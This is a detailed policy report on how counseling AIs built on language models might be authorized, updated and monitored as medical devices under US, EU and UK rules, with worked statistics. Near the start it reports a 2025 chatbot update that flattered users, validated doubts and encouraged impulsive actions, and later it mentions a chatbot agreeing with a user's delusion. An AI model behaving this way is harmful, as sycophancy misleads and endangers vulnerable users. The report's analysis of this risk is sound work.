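Regulators usually use "adaptive algorithm" to mean one that learns during use, and sometimes one that is retrained on a schedule. A 2019 FDA discussion paper contrasted adaptive algorithms with "locked" ones, which always give the same result for the same input. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the agency's AI work before this year largely concerned predictive or adaptive machine learning.

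A counseling AI built on a large language model fits neither category well. Its parameters normally stay fixed between releases, so it isn't adaptive in this sense, but its replies vary, so it isn't locked either. When it appears to learn about a patient by saving notes on her and rereading them before each session, the notes change what it says to her but not the model.

Edits and replacements probably matter more for these products. An employee can add a sentence to the software's standing instructions in a minute and alter every conversation that follows. A supplier's update can do the same without anyone at the counseling company doing anything. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users. OpenAI said its usual tests before release had looked good, but the updated model also validated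 doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which are worse faults in a therapist than in a general chatbot.

### Change plans under American law

The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. FDA applies this to improvements too, so a company that makes its crisis detection much better may have to apply again.

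In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the device law to ease this problem. FDA may now authorize a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with a device, and the maker can later make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission. Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, before FDA had explicit authority for them. Section 515C also limits one kind of gradual decline by requiring a competitor that seeks 510(k) clearance through comparison with such a device to use the version FDA originally authorized, not one the maker later changed under the plan.

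FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. (Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, calls the December text "initial guidance", but it was already final.) FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to AI-enabled devices in the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval pathways. A plan has three parts:

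1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. FDA expects a limited number, each specific enough for the maker to test.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them. FDA divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

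The impact assessment matters most for trial evidence. According to Sidley (2023), the draft guidance required the maker to discuss how each change affects the others and their combined effect. Baumhardt (2025) found in *Small Change* that the final version hardly altered the required components. The assessment also compares the changed device with the version before any of the changes, which is the right comparison for a trial result too.

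RAPS (2024) reported that FDA can authorize a plan only as part of authorizing the device. No counseling AI has been authorized, so none has a plan. A company that sells its chatbot as a wellness product can replace the whole model without telling FDA, while a company that runs a trial and wins authorization needs permission for much smaller changes. Some companies may stay in the wellness category for that reason.

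In January 2025, FDA issued a broader draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life, including after sale. Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers* describes it. The law firms Covington, Hall Render and Wilson Sonsini mention no final version in their August 2026 accounts of FDA's approach to AI, so it is probably still a draft.

### An outline plan for a counseling AI

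The example here is a hypothetical prescription counseling AI that FDA has authorized for adults with moderate depression. It offers a twelve-session program, sends alerts to a clinician, and runs on another company's foundation model. The table sorts changes the maker might want to make. FDA has not ruled on any of them, so the middle column is a judgment based on the guidance.

| Change | Could the plan cover it? | Condition or reason |
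| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain the crisis detector on newly labeled conversations | Yes | It must miss no more crises than the original detector, with a limit on false alarms |
| Reword instructions about tone, homework or session summaries | Yes | The program stays the same, and clinicians find no more unacceptable replies than before |
| Add topics that the software must refer to a clinician | Yes | Mistaken refusals stay below a set rate |
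| Move to the supplier's next version of the same model | Doubtful | The maker cannot describe a model that does not exist yet |
| Switch to another supplier's model | Probably not | Nearly everything the patient reads could change |
| Let the model learn from each conversation | Probably not | Testers would have no stable version to examine |
| Treat adolescents, or add post-traumatic stress disorder | No | The intended use changes |
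| Stop sending alerts to a clinician | No | The trial tested a supervised product |

The protocol would then give a test for each permitted change. For the crisis detector, the maker could set aside 800 conversations that contain a hint of suicide and never show them to its developers. If the old and new detectors each catch about 90% of the hints, 800 conversations are enough to rule out a drop of 5 percentage points. Stored conversations work for the detector because it only reads them, but a reworded instruction can change the AI's replies, so it has to be tested in new conversations.

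Update procedures would cover how the maker informs clinicians, how quickly it can restore the old version, and what happens to patients in the middle of treatment. A patient in week six of treatment might reasonably be upset if her AI counselor's manner changed overnight. The maker could let current patients finish with the old version and give the new one only to new patients.

In the impact assessment, the maker would have to look for changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose the maker's filter wrongly blocks 2% of ordinary messages, and the supplier's next model also wrongly refuses 2%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of 40-message sessions with at least one mistaken refusal rises from the earlier 55% to about 80%. A maker that tested the filter only with the old model, and the new model only without the filter, would have found both error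 rates tolerable.

The doubtful row is also the most commercially important. Baumhardt and FDA both describe a plan as a list of specific changes, but a maker that depends on a supplier's model can specify only the tests the next model must pass. Hall Render sees the same tension between these plans and generative AI. The plan that FDA authorized for UpDoc's insulin app avoids this tension by requiring the dosing rule to stay deterministic, but a counseling AI has no equivalent central rule.

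### Europe and Britain

In the EU, notified bodies (private organizations that member states designate to certify devices) review devices before sale. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a maker needs its notified body's approval for changes that could affect the safety or performance of a device in the highest-risk class. For lower-class devices that a notified body certifies, the maker must report substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. One example of the highest class in EU guidance is therapy software that adapts the treatment of depression based on its own diagnostic feedback. A counseling AI that scores the PHQ-9 and adjusts its sessions to the result could therefore fall in that class.

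"Significant change" has a narrower meaning in the regulation. Devices certified under the older EU directives may stay on sale until the transitional period ends in 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, but only if their makers do not significantly change the design or intended purpose. A company that added free conversation to an older app of scripted exercises would probably lose that permission.

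The AI Act also requires a maker to have a high-risk AI system assessed again after a "substantial modification", which the act defines as a change not foreseen in the first assessment that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the maker determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications under Article 43. This resembles the American plan, but a maker with approval under the AI Act would still need approval under the device rules.

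The act originally applied its high-risk duties to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to August 2, 2028. The European Commission had also proposed in December 2025 to revise the device rules, which would take medical devices out of the part of the act where those duties apply directly. A company planning a trial now can't be sure which of these duties will apply when the results arrive.

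British law derives from older EU directives, which let manufacturers certify much low-risk software themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has planned for years to reform this. Its 2022 roadmap includes a project on AI that changes, called Ship of Theseus after the ancient puzzle of whether a ship remains the same once every plank has been replaced. In October 2023, the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada published joint principles for change plans, which should be bounded, based on risk and evidence, and transparent to users.

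The MHRA also has a digital mental health program with NICE, the health guidance body. The program's February 2025 guidance helps makers work out whether their product is a medical device and in which class. Those questions come before any change plan, and the guidance does not cover how much evidence an updated chatbot needs. Britain is still developing its rules on generative AI. American and British officials discussed frameworks better suited to the technology at an industry conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

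### What FDA asked about changes in 2026

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper treats the pre-sale competency assessment as a baseline for later versions. After a change to the model, the instructions, the safeguards or another component, the maker would repeat the same tests and compare the results. Wilson Sonsini's summary adds that the maker would also test on a fixed schedule, so it could not avoid testing by declaring that nothing had changed.

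The paper does not settle which changes FDA would have to review before release. Its options range from a record in the maker's own quality system to authorization before release. According to Innolitics, question 22 is about which changes could be handled within the quality system. The number of people who might notice a change is a poor guide to how much review it needs. A new color scheme hardly matters even though every patient sees it, but a change to one sentence about when to mention a crisis line could matter a great deal to the few patients it affects.

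Question 24 is about updates that the supplier starts. Lenz points out that the current quality rules require a maker to retest after a design change, but generative AI may change without any distinct change by the maker. When a supplier replaces the model, the maker has not redesigned anything and may not even know about the replacement. FDA mentions two remedies, contracts and technical controls. A contract can require notice of updates and let the maker stay on a dated version. Innolitics proposed a technical control to FDA in October 2024, in which makers would rerun a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes.

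A nightly test detects some changes more easily than others. If an update raises the rate of harmful replies to a certain message from 2% to 10%, and the maker sends that message 20 times a night, the expected number of harmful replies rises from 0.4 to 2 a night. One bad night is weak evidence, but over a week the expected total is about 14 instead of 3, which is hard to miss. If the update only makes the software slightly worse at choosing homework, the test may never detect it.

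Many device makers also lack basic information about the model they depend on. Hall Render notes that a foundation model can determine when the product refuses to answer and how it handles sensitive content, while the maker may know little about how the supplier trained or evaluated the model. FDA therefore asks whether suppliers could voluntarily submit a master file, a confidential file on the model sent directly to FDA. Device makers could refer to it in their applications with the supplier's permission. It might describe the model's training data, known failures, safety limits and any commitment to announce updates.

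A master file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to prove its own device safe and effective. It's also unclear why a supplier would volunteer to file one. Innolitics quotes FDA's acknowledgment that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose", and medical products may be a small part of a large AI company's revenue. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has since August 2025 required most suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limits. That helps a maker understand a new version, but it doesn't show whether depressed patients will do as well with it.

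### When version 2 may inherit the trial of version 1

The old result still holds after changes that leave the treatment the same, such as moving to faster servers or repairing a login page. A change to the conversation itself needs some evidence that patients will still benefit as much.

Makers of biological medicines face a similar problem, because moving to a new factory can subtly alter the product. Under ICH Q5E, an international guideline, they can rely on their old trials if laboratory comparisons show that the product is highly similar and that any remaining differences should not affect patients. If the comparisons leave doubt, they may need new clinical studies. This approach requires them to know which properties of a protein affect patients. For a counseling AI, benchmarks would have to replace the laboratory comparisons, and nobody has yet shown that benchmark scores predict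 whether patients recover.

If version 2 misses more crises or agrees with more delusions when the benchmarks are repeated, that is a reason to reject it, but a good score isn't enough to extend version 1's claim of parity to it. There is some evidence that part of a product's skill survives a new foundation model, since Limbic's reasoning layer helped four models about equally. But experts judged this by rating single sessions, and the four could still differ in how much they help patients over twelve weeks.

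The most convincing test is to assign new patients at random to version 1 or version 2 and compare their PHQ-9 scores. This needs no therapists, so it costs far less than the original trial. Showing that version 2 is less than 1 point worse would again take about 636 patients per group. A company with a popular product could recruit that many people in days, but would still have to wait twelve weeks for the outcome. Software has an advantage over human care here because the company can keep an exact copy of the old treatment as a comparator.

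Passing this comparison still doesn't guarantee that version 2 inherits the claim. Suppose version 1 passed its trial as in the report's first example, ending 0.4 points worse than therapists, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.6 and a margin of 2. Version 2 then ends 0.3 points worse than version 1, with 636 patients per group and an interval from −0.3 to 0.9. The estimated difference between version 2 and therapists is the sum of the two:

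d = d₁ + d₂, with a 95% interval of d ± √(h₁² + h₂²)

where h₁ and h₂ are the distances the two intervals extend on either side. Here d is 0.7 and the interval extends about 1.35 points, so it runs from −0.65 to 2.05. Version 2 is within 1 point of version 1, and version 1 is within 2 points of therapists, but the evidence doesn't show that version 2 is within 2 points of therapists. If version 2 had matched version 1 exactly, the upper end would have been 1.75 and the claim would have survived.

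The uncertainty from the first trial remains in every later calculation, no matter how many patients the company enrolls to compare versions. A company that expects to update often should therefore enroll more patients in the first trial than it needs to pass. The calculation also assumes that version 1 would compare as well with therapists among today's patients as it did in the trial. This constancy assumption gets weaker as the trial ages.

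### Five updates that each lose a point

If the company updates its product five times, and each version has to be no more than 1 PHQ-9 point worse than the last, every update could pass even though the fifth is 5 points worse than the product in the original trial. That is more than the benefit of therapy in the earlier examples, so the software could leave patients worse off than no treatment.

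As with a series of competing products, it is very unlikely that every update would lose the full point, and smaller losses are more realistic. The table assumes that each update truly loses 0.4 points and the company tests it with 636 patients per group and a margin of 1 point.

| Update | Largest loss allowed if compared with the last version | Largest loss allowed if compared with the original | True loss since the original | Chance of passing against the last version | Chance of passing against the original |
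| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 49% | 9% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 49% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 49% | Under 0.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 49% | Under 0.1% |

If every candidate is 0.4 points worse than the version it replaces, the chance that five in a row pass a test against the previous version is only about 3%. But when a candidate fails, the company builds and tests another. It needs about ten attempts to release five updates, which together leave its patients 2 points worse off. This can happen without any cheating. The developers might be optimizing for something else, such as how long users stay, and losing a little therapeutic benefit with each update.

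Comparing each release with the original stops the decline because the permitted loss no longer resets with each update. The product would almost certainly fail this comparison by the third update in the table. FDA's impact assessment likewise compares the changed device with the device before any changes. But a PCCP for a counseling AI would need to compare patients' outcomes as well as benchmark scores, since most benchmarks would not detect a loss of 0.4 PHQ-9 points.

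It is also worth comparing each new version with the one it would replace. Suppose one update raises scores by 1 point and the next lowers them by 1.5. The later version is only half a point worse than the original and may well pass, but patients would be using a model that scores 1.5 points lower than the one they had before. Comparison with the original is the right way to test the company's claim, but the decision to release should rest on comparison with the current version.

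The original may already be somewhat worse than therapists, so a further allowance of 1 point should not extend the trial's margin. The company has to add the losses together, as in the calculation for version 2, and check the total against the margin it set for therapists. At some point it should also compare the product directly with therapists again. A new foundation model or a marked change in who uses the product would be a good occasion.

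### Freezing a version

A company could avoid all this by selling the exact version it tested and never changing it. That is the cleanest way to support a claim of parity, but it may leave patients with a fault the company already knows how to fix.

A product might have 100,000 new patients a year, 1% of whom hint at suicide. The tested version misses 10% of the hints, or 100 a year, and an update would miss only 5%. If the company holds the update back for six months, the old version misses about 25 hints that the new one would have caught. But if the update also made the therapy 1 PHQ-9 point less effective, releasing it would mean about 5 fewer recoveries per 100 patients by the earlier estimate from COBRA, or 2,500 among the 50,000 people who start treatment in those six months. Both numbers are too large to ignore, and the company won't know how many recoveries it would lose unless it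 measures the update's effect on the therapy.

Device law lets a maker with premarket approval make certain changes that enhance safety before FDA has approved them, as long as it files the right supplement. With a language model, it is hard to prove that a change only enhances safety. An instruction to be more careful about suicide may also make the software more hesitant with a patient who only wants to talk about a bereavement.

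Companies can reduce the conflict between releasing safety improvements promptly and running a long trial by separating the crisis detector from the conversational model. They can improve the detector quickly and test it on stored conversations, and it doesn't affect the therapeutic conversation until it detects a possible crisis. A company could then give everyone the better detector at once and randomly assign patients to the old or new conversational model for twelve weeks, so no patient would have to go without a known safety improvement for the sake of the comparison. The separation isn't complete, because a more sensitive detector interrupts more sessions, but testers can count the interruptions.

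A company that rents its foundation model can freeze a version only for as long as the supplier offers it. Suppliers sometimes retire old models with a few months' notice, which may be too little time to plan, run and analyze a twelve-week comparison. The company could instead use an open-weight model, which it can run on its own servers indefinitely, or negotiate continued access to the tested version for research. Transcripts of the old version can't replace it in the comparison, because they don't show how it would respond to new patients. If the tested version becomes unavailable before the company has compared the new version with it, the company will have to run another trial against therapists or stop claiming parity with them.

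## Whether monitoring after release can replace proof before it

Because a counseling AI may change before its trial ends, some people would ask for less evidence before release and more afterward. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring once patients use it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three possible forms of monitoring: rerunning the maker's benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance as the users, the data or the model change. MedTech Dive reports that makers would be responsible for this work, though clinicians, hospitals and payers might have a role.

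Existing law provides some basis for accepting monitoring after release in place of some proof before it. Since 1997, Congress has required FDA to consider, when a maker seeks premarket approval, whether controls after sale could reduce the evidence of effectiveness needed beforehand.

### Arguments for and against the exchange

Innolitics, which has lobbied since 2024 for monitoring to replace proof before release and sells related services, regards trials and monitoring as two controls on the same risk. The developer must pay for a trial before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is on sale, so it can catch failures that nobody predicted.

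Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that the telemedicine lobby ATA Action urged FDA in October to compare AI devices with the care patients would realistically receive without them. In rural or poor areas that may be a six-month waiting list or no care at all, so delaying release can also harm patients. But delay does harm only if the software is better than waiting, and in the small Wysa trial it was not.

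More data would not make up for the lack of a comparison group. Data on a million users could give a very precise estimate of the average improvement without showing how much of it the software caused.

Software can also reach patients faster than evidence about its effects accumulates. Suppose a counseling AI causes two extra suicide attempts per 1,000 patients over twelve weeks. A trial of 500 people would cause about one extra attempt. If the company released it to 500,000 people at once, about 1,000 extra attempts would occur before anyone had a full set of twelve-week outcomes. Monitoring can protect patients only if the company limits how fast it adds them.

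FDA has similarly approved some drugs before their benefit was confirmed, sometimes with bad results. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on early evidence and required the maker to confirm the benefit afterward. The confirming trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Congress now lets FDA require that such trials be under way before it grants this kind of approval. A company that promises to monitor its counseling AI could likewise have the monitoring running before the first patient enrolls.

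Skeptics of early release also want monitoring, but in addition to trials. According to FDA minutes, Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen called for strong postmarket monitoring in November 2024, a year before his colleague Michael Abrams asked the same committee for rigorous trials. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that FDA may rely heavily on companies to provide updates. That would leave the search for problems to the companies, which have the most to lose from finding any.

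### TEMPO, a limited test of the exchange

FDA is already trying a version of the exchange in TEMPO, the pilot that Limbic has joined. TEMPO works with ACCESS, a Medicare payment model whose first participants started in July 2026. ACCESS pays health care organizations regularly for managing a chronic condition and ties payment to measurable results. Makers in TEMPO may offer a device that FDA has not authorized to or through those organizations, and FDA agrees not to enforce certain rules. The table gives the main terms, from FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*.

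| Subject | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Places | Up to about ten U.S.-based makers in each of four clinical areas, one of which is depression or anxiety |
| Rules FDA may leave unenforced | Premarket authorization, the rules for investigational devices, and the federal rules on informed consent and ethics boards |
| Devices | Only those for use with clinician-supervised outpatient care, and without potential for serious risk |
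| Data | Makers propose performance goals, a statistical plan, and interim reports on matters such as adverse events, perhaps every six months |
| Afterward | FDA expects makers to apply for ordinary authorization, using the pilot data and other evidence |

According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, organizations in ACCESS must get enhanced consent from patients before using a TEMPO device and tell them that it is part of the pilot. These requirements protect patients, but an ethics board would also examine whether the study was worth its risks.

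ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that FDA has not specified the amount or quality of evidence a company needs to enter the TEMPO pilot. The agency asks for data suggesting that the device is adequately safe and could plausibly help. But FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) warns that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their uses in the pilot.

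FDA had chosen four companies for its pilot by late August 2026, two of them for behavioral health. Limbic's service, Unpacked, is for Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety. An AI voice agent phones them at scheduled times for 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy. Clinicians review each patient's progress and what was said in the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time, and can take over. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that the service works on a landline and Limbic sent FDA more than 100 pages of documentation, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies.

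SonderMind's smartphone app is for adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Patients use it alongside therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reports that it is not for people with suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the app converses freely, so it may not be a counseling AI.

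In the behavioral health part of ACCESS, Medicare tracks symptoms with the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. FDA's list of participants has columns for intended uses and contraindications but none for performance goals. ArentFox Schiff considers it an open question how those goals will fit with the ACCESS measures. Neither company has released results from the pilot. If Limbic reports every six months, its first report would reach FDA in about February 2027.

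### What TEMPO can show without a comparison group

Neither the pilot's terms nor FDA's training module, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, mentions a comparison group. A company could include one in its statistical plan, but FDA does not ask for one.

Suppose Unpacked's patients start with an average PHQ-9 score of 15 and end with 9. Some of that six-point drop would come from natural recovery, some from clinicians' attention, and some from normal fluctuation in scores, because people tend to seek help in a bad week. If the wider group patients come from averages 10, and scores a week apart have a correlation of 0.8, people who scored 15 on enrollment would average about 14 a week later without treatment or lasting change.

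Medicare intends to publish each organization's results, adjusted for differences in patients' risk. This allows a rough comparison between organizations, but the adjustment covers only what is in the records, which may not show a patient's motivation or whether her daughter visits every day.

Paying a company by results gives it a reason to help its patients, but also to enroll people who were likely to improve anyway. Ross Harper, Limbic's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that employing its own clinicians lets the company take on risk for the outcome. Medicare could discourage selective enrollment by requiring organizations to report how many eligible people they turned away.

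TEMPO could still show how many older patients finish a course of telephone therapy, how often clinicians intervene, and whether alerts reach them in time. If most patients quit after two calls, or many got worse, FDA would have good reason to doubt the product. But good scores would not show that the AI matches therapists, or that it would be safe without clinicians.

### Why existing surveillance misses harm from conversation

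Regulators designed their current systems mostly for physical devices.

| System | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| U.S. adverse event reports | Makers generally have 30 days to tell FDA once they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if it happened again |
| Section 522 studies | FDA can order makers of some moderate- and high-risk devices to study them after sale, for instance when a failure would probably have serious consequences. The studies usually last up to three years |
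| Registries | Clinicians record everyone who receives a device, such as an artificial hip, and follow what happens to them |
| European Union | Makers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner after a death, and must run a surveillance plan |
| Great Britain | Makers have had similar duties since June 2025, and patients and clinicians can report problems through the Yellow Card scheme |

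A maker's duty to report harm depends on its finding out about the harm. A surgeon who removes a broken hip implant can see what failed and will probably tell the maker. A patient whose depression deepens after a bad conversation may stop logging in, and if she takes an overdose, her family may not know that she used the software. The only evidence may be in a transcript that nobody has read. A careless company could therefore file fewer reports than a careful one, even if its product is less safe. If 50 users of one product attempt suicide and its maker learns of 10% of the attempts, it has five to report. A maker that learns of 30% of 30 attempts has nine.

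Many harms don't meet the legal definition of a serious injury either. US rules define it as one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent damage. That probably excludes a six-point rise in a patient's PHQ-9 score, or a patient no longer seeing friends because she talks to the chatbot every evening.

Reports also lack a denominator. Twelve suicide attempts would be alarming among 1,000 patients and unremarkable among 100,000, but a consumer app's maker may know only the number of downloads, which differs from the number of users because some people never open the app and others have two accounts. Hip registries avoid this problem because each implant requires an operation at a known hospital on a known date. A counseling AI available only by prescription could have a similar registry, but one would be hard to build for an app that anyone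 can download.

Even with a complete set of reports, the company could not tell which attempts the software caused. If 200 of 100,000 depressed patients would have attempted suicide anyway, and the software causes 40 more attempts, the company receives 240 reports that look much alike. A few transcripts might show the software encouraging the attempt, but most would contain a depressed person's messages and some ordinary replies.

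A section 522 study could collect better data, but the maker may take up to 15 months after FDA's order to begin. By then, the maker may have replaced the version that prompted the order.

Privacy makes transcripts harder to use than data from a glucose monitor. Patients may tell the software things they have told nobody else. Removing their names does not always hide who they are, because someone in a small town might recognize a neighbor from the details of her divorce.

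General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside both these systems and FDA's review before sale. If only the makers of purpose-built products must report harm, only those products will have a record of it, and they may look more dangerous as a result.

FDA's advisers discussed remedies in November 2024, including periodic review of chat transcripts and a central database of errors, according to RAPS. Medical Device Network described a paper that proposes building mandatory feedback into the interface of AI health tools. This feedback would reveal rude or confusing replies quickly, but users may rate harmful replies highly, such as when a chatbot agrees with a man's delusion that his coworkers are spying on him.

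### A monitoring system for counseling AI

A better system would need to be in place before release and might work like this:

1. The prescriber registers every patient, with a starting PHQ-9 score and the software version, and obtains consent to transcript review and to the use of health records.
2. Each month, clinicians who do not work for the company read a random sample of conversations and judge them against limits set beforehand.
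3. Automated detectors screen all conversations for signs of crisis, and testers keep measuring how often the detectors are wrong.
4. Patients complete the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 on a fixed schedule, and staff contact those who have stopped using the software.
5. Analysts link the register to records of hospital admissions, self-harm and deaths.
6. Independent statisticians compare the number of serious events with the number expected, using a rule that they fixed in advance.
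7. If the results cross the limit, the company stops enrolling patients, tells FDA, and offers current patients a human clinician.

The last step has to protect people already using the software. Cutting them off suddenly could cause some of the harm the system is meant to prevent.

Random sampling works well for finding common faults. If clinicians read 500 of a month's 100,000 conversations and find an unacceptable reply in 2%, the true figure is probably between about 1% and 3%. But if one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, a sample of 500 will probably contain none, so finding rare crises requires software that screens every conversation.

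Following up patients who leave is tedious but necessary, because they may have improved less than those who stay, as they had in the ieso study.

Medicare is a good setting for linked records, because its claims can show hospital admissions even for patients who no longer answer the phone.

### Why most alerts are false

Most alerts from the crisis detector in the earlier example were false, and a more accurate detector can have an even higher share of false alerts if crises are rarer. For example, a detector might flag 95% of conversations that involve a crisis (its sensitivity) and correctly leave 99% of the others alone (its specificity), in a setting where one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis.

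| Per 100,000 conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 with a crisis | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 without | 999 | 98,901 |

The detector sends 1,094 alerts, and 95 of them, or about 1 in 12, are true. The general formula for the share of alerts that are true is

PPV = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)]

where Se is the sensitivity, Sp is the specificity and p is the share of conversations that involve a crisis. In a clinic where one conversation in 100 involves a crisis, the same detector's alerts would be true about half the time. A company therefore can't assume that a detector tested on high-risk patients will work as well for everyone else.

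Checking all 1,094 alerts may be worth it to find 95 people in crisis, but reviewers who see eleven false alarms for every true one may start to skim. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the alerts to about 195. But if the stricter setting also lowered sensitivity to 85%, the detector would miss 15 crises instead of 5. The software could instead respond to each alert by asking the patient directly about suicide, and send a clinician the cases where the answer is worrying or missing.

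Alert counts are also a poor measure of whether a product is getting more dangerous. If the number of real crises doubled from 100 to 200, alerts would rise by only 9%, from 1,094 to about 1,188. If specificity fell from 99% to 98.8%, perhaps because users picked up a new slang phrase, alerts would rise to about 1,294 with no increase in crises. The monitoring system should count the crises that clinicians confirm.

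The crises the detector misses are harder to count. Clinicians would have to read about 20,000 unflagged conversations to find one of the five missed in every 100,000. With a second detector that works differently, they can estimate the number with less reading. Suppose clinicians confirm 80 crises flagged by detector A and 70 flagged by detector B, including 56 flagged by both. A caught 56 of B's 70, so its sensitivity is about 80%, and the total number of crises is about 80 / 0.8, or 100. Together the two detectors found 94, leaving about six that neither found.

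The estimate assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes. Two language models trained on similar text may both miss the same veiled hint, in which case the estimate of missed crises would be too low. The same problem would affect the "machine-based supervisory agents" that FDA's discussion paper suggests might do some of the monitoring. Hospital records provide a partial check, since staff can read the last conversations of every patient admitted after self-harm and see whether either detector raised an alert.

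### A stopping rule fixed in advance

Monitors who check the data repeatedly will eventually see something alarming by chance. If they run an ordinary significance test ten times as the data accumulate, with a 5% false-alarm rate each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If they have no rule for when to act, they may also explain away a real signal, especially if the company employs them.

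A sequential test allows repeated checks while controlling the overall error rate. American vaccine researchers use tests of this kind to check new vaccines weekly. In a simple version, the statisticians calculate

L = x ln R − (R − 1)E

where x is the number of serious events so far, E is the number expected if the AI adds no risk, and R is the increase they want to detect. If they want to detect a doubling of risk, R is 2. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a true doubling. They then sound the alarm when L reaches 2.89, conclude that the risk has not doubled when it falls to −2.25, and otherwise continue.

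Suppose that two in every 1,000 patients would have a serious event within twelve weeks even without the AI.

| Patients followed for twelve weeks | Events expected | Sound the alarm at | Rule out a doubling at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 5 | 12 or more | 3 or fewer |
| 5,000 | 10 | 19 or more | 11 or fewer |
| 10,000 | 20 | 34 or more | 25 or fewer |

If the AI doubles the risk, the test will reach a decision after about 3,100 patients on average. By then, about 12 events will have occurred instead of 6. The six extra events are a serious harm, though far less than an uncontrolled release would cause. Ruling out smaller increases would take many more patients, as the earlier calculations for self-harm showed.

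The test depends on an accurate expected rate. If these patients were sicker than the statisticians thought, and three in 1,000 would have had an event anyway, a harmless product would set off the alarm about half the time. If they were healthier than expected, the test could miss a real increase. Past records help to set the rate, but people who choose an AI may differ from earlier patients in ways that nobody recorded. A randomized comparison group solves this problem by supplying the expected rate directly.

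### Randomizing the release

Monitoring can show how often the software gives unacceptable replies, how many patients quit or get worse, and whether these figures change after an update. It can also reveal a large harm that almost never happens without the software. But a randomized comparison is needed to show whether patients improved because of the AI and whether they would have done better with a therapist. The company can randomize patients during the release, so it does not have to finish the comparison beforehand.

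The simplest method is a lottery. If 4,000 patients want a product that has room for 2,000, the clinic can draw names for the places and offer everyone else access three months later. Oregon held a lottery in 2008 because it had too few places in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Researchers compared lottery winners with losers and estimated that coverage reduced the share of people who screened positive for depression by about nine percentage points. The lottery shared the places fairly and produced far better evidence than a survey of enrolled people would have.

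A staggered release randomizes the order in which clinics introduce the AI. If 40 clinics plan to use it, ten could start each quarter, so that all of them have it by the fourth. Investigators would compare ten clinics that have the AI with 30 that do not in the first quarter, and 20 with 20 in the second. Comparing clinics in the same quarter keeps investigators from mistaking the effects of a hard winter or a new drug for effects of the AI.

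Not everyone offered the AI will use it, which makes its effect harder to detect. In SPOT, the large self-harm trial, only 39% of patients took up the online skills training. If 40% use the AI and it improves their PHQ-9 scores by 2 points, the average benefit among everyone offered it is 0.8 points. A lottery would need about 1,000 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that, assuming a standard deviation of 5.5. Randomizing whole clinics requires more patients, because those at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 patients per clinic and a within-clinic correlation of 0.02, the number roughly doubles.

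TEMPO would suit this approach because FDA already limits the number of companies in it, and organizations that join ACCESS could start using a device on randomly chosen dates. Medicare claims would cover admissions both for patients using the software and for those still waiting for it. Staff would have to collect PHQ-9 scores from the waiting patients too, because claims do not contain them.

Lotteries and staggered releases usually compare the AI with the care people already get, so they can show whether adding it helps. To test whether the AI works as well as therapists, some of the clinics would also have to offer therapists and randomly assign patients who would accept either. FDA could let the company treat a limited number of patients under clinicians' supervision while the comparison with existing care runs, and allow wider release only if the sequential test has not triggered an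 alarm and the AI has proved better than existing care. The company could charge for the product in the meantime, but it would have to wait for the results of the comparison with therapists before advertising that its AI treats depression as well as they do.
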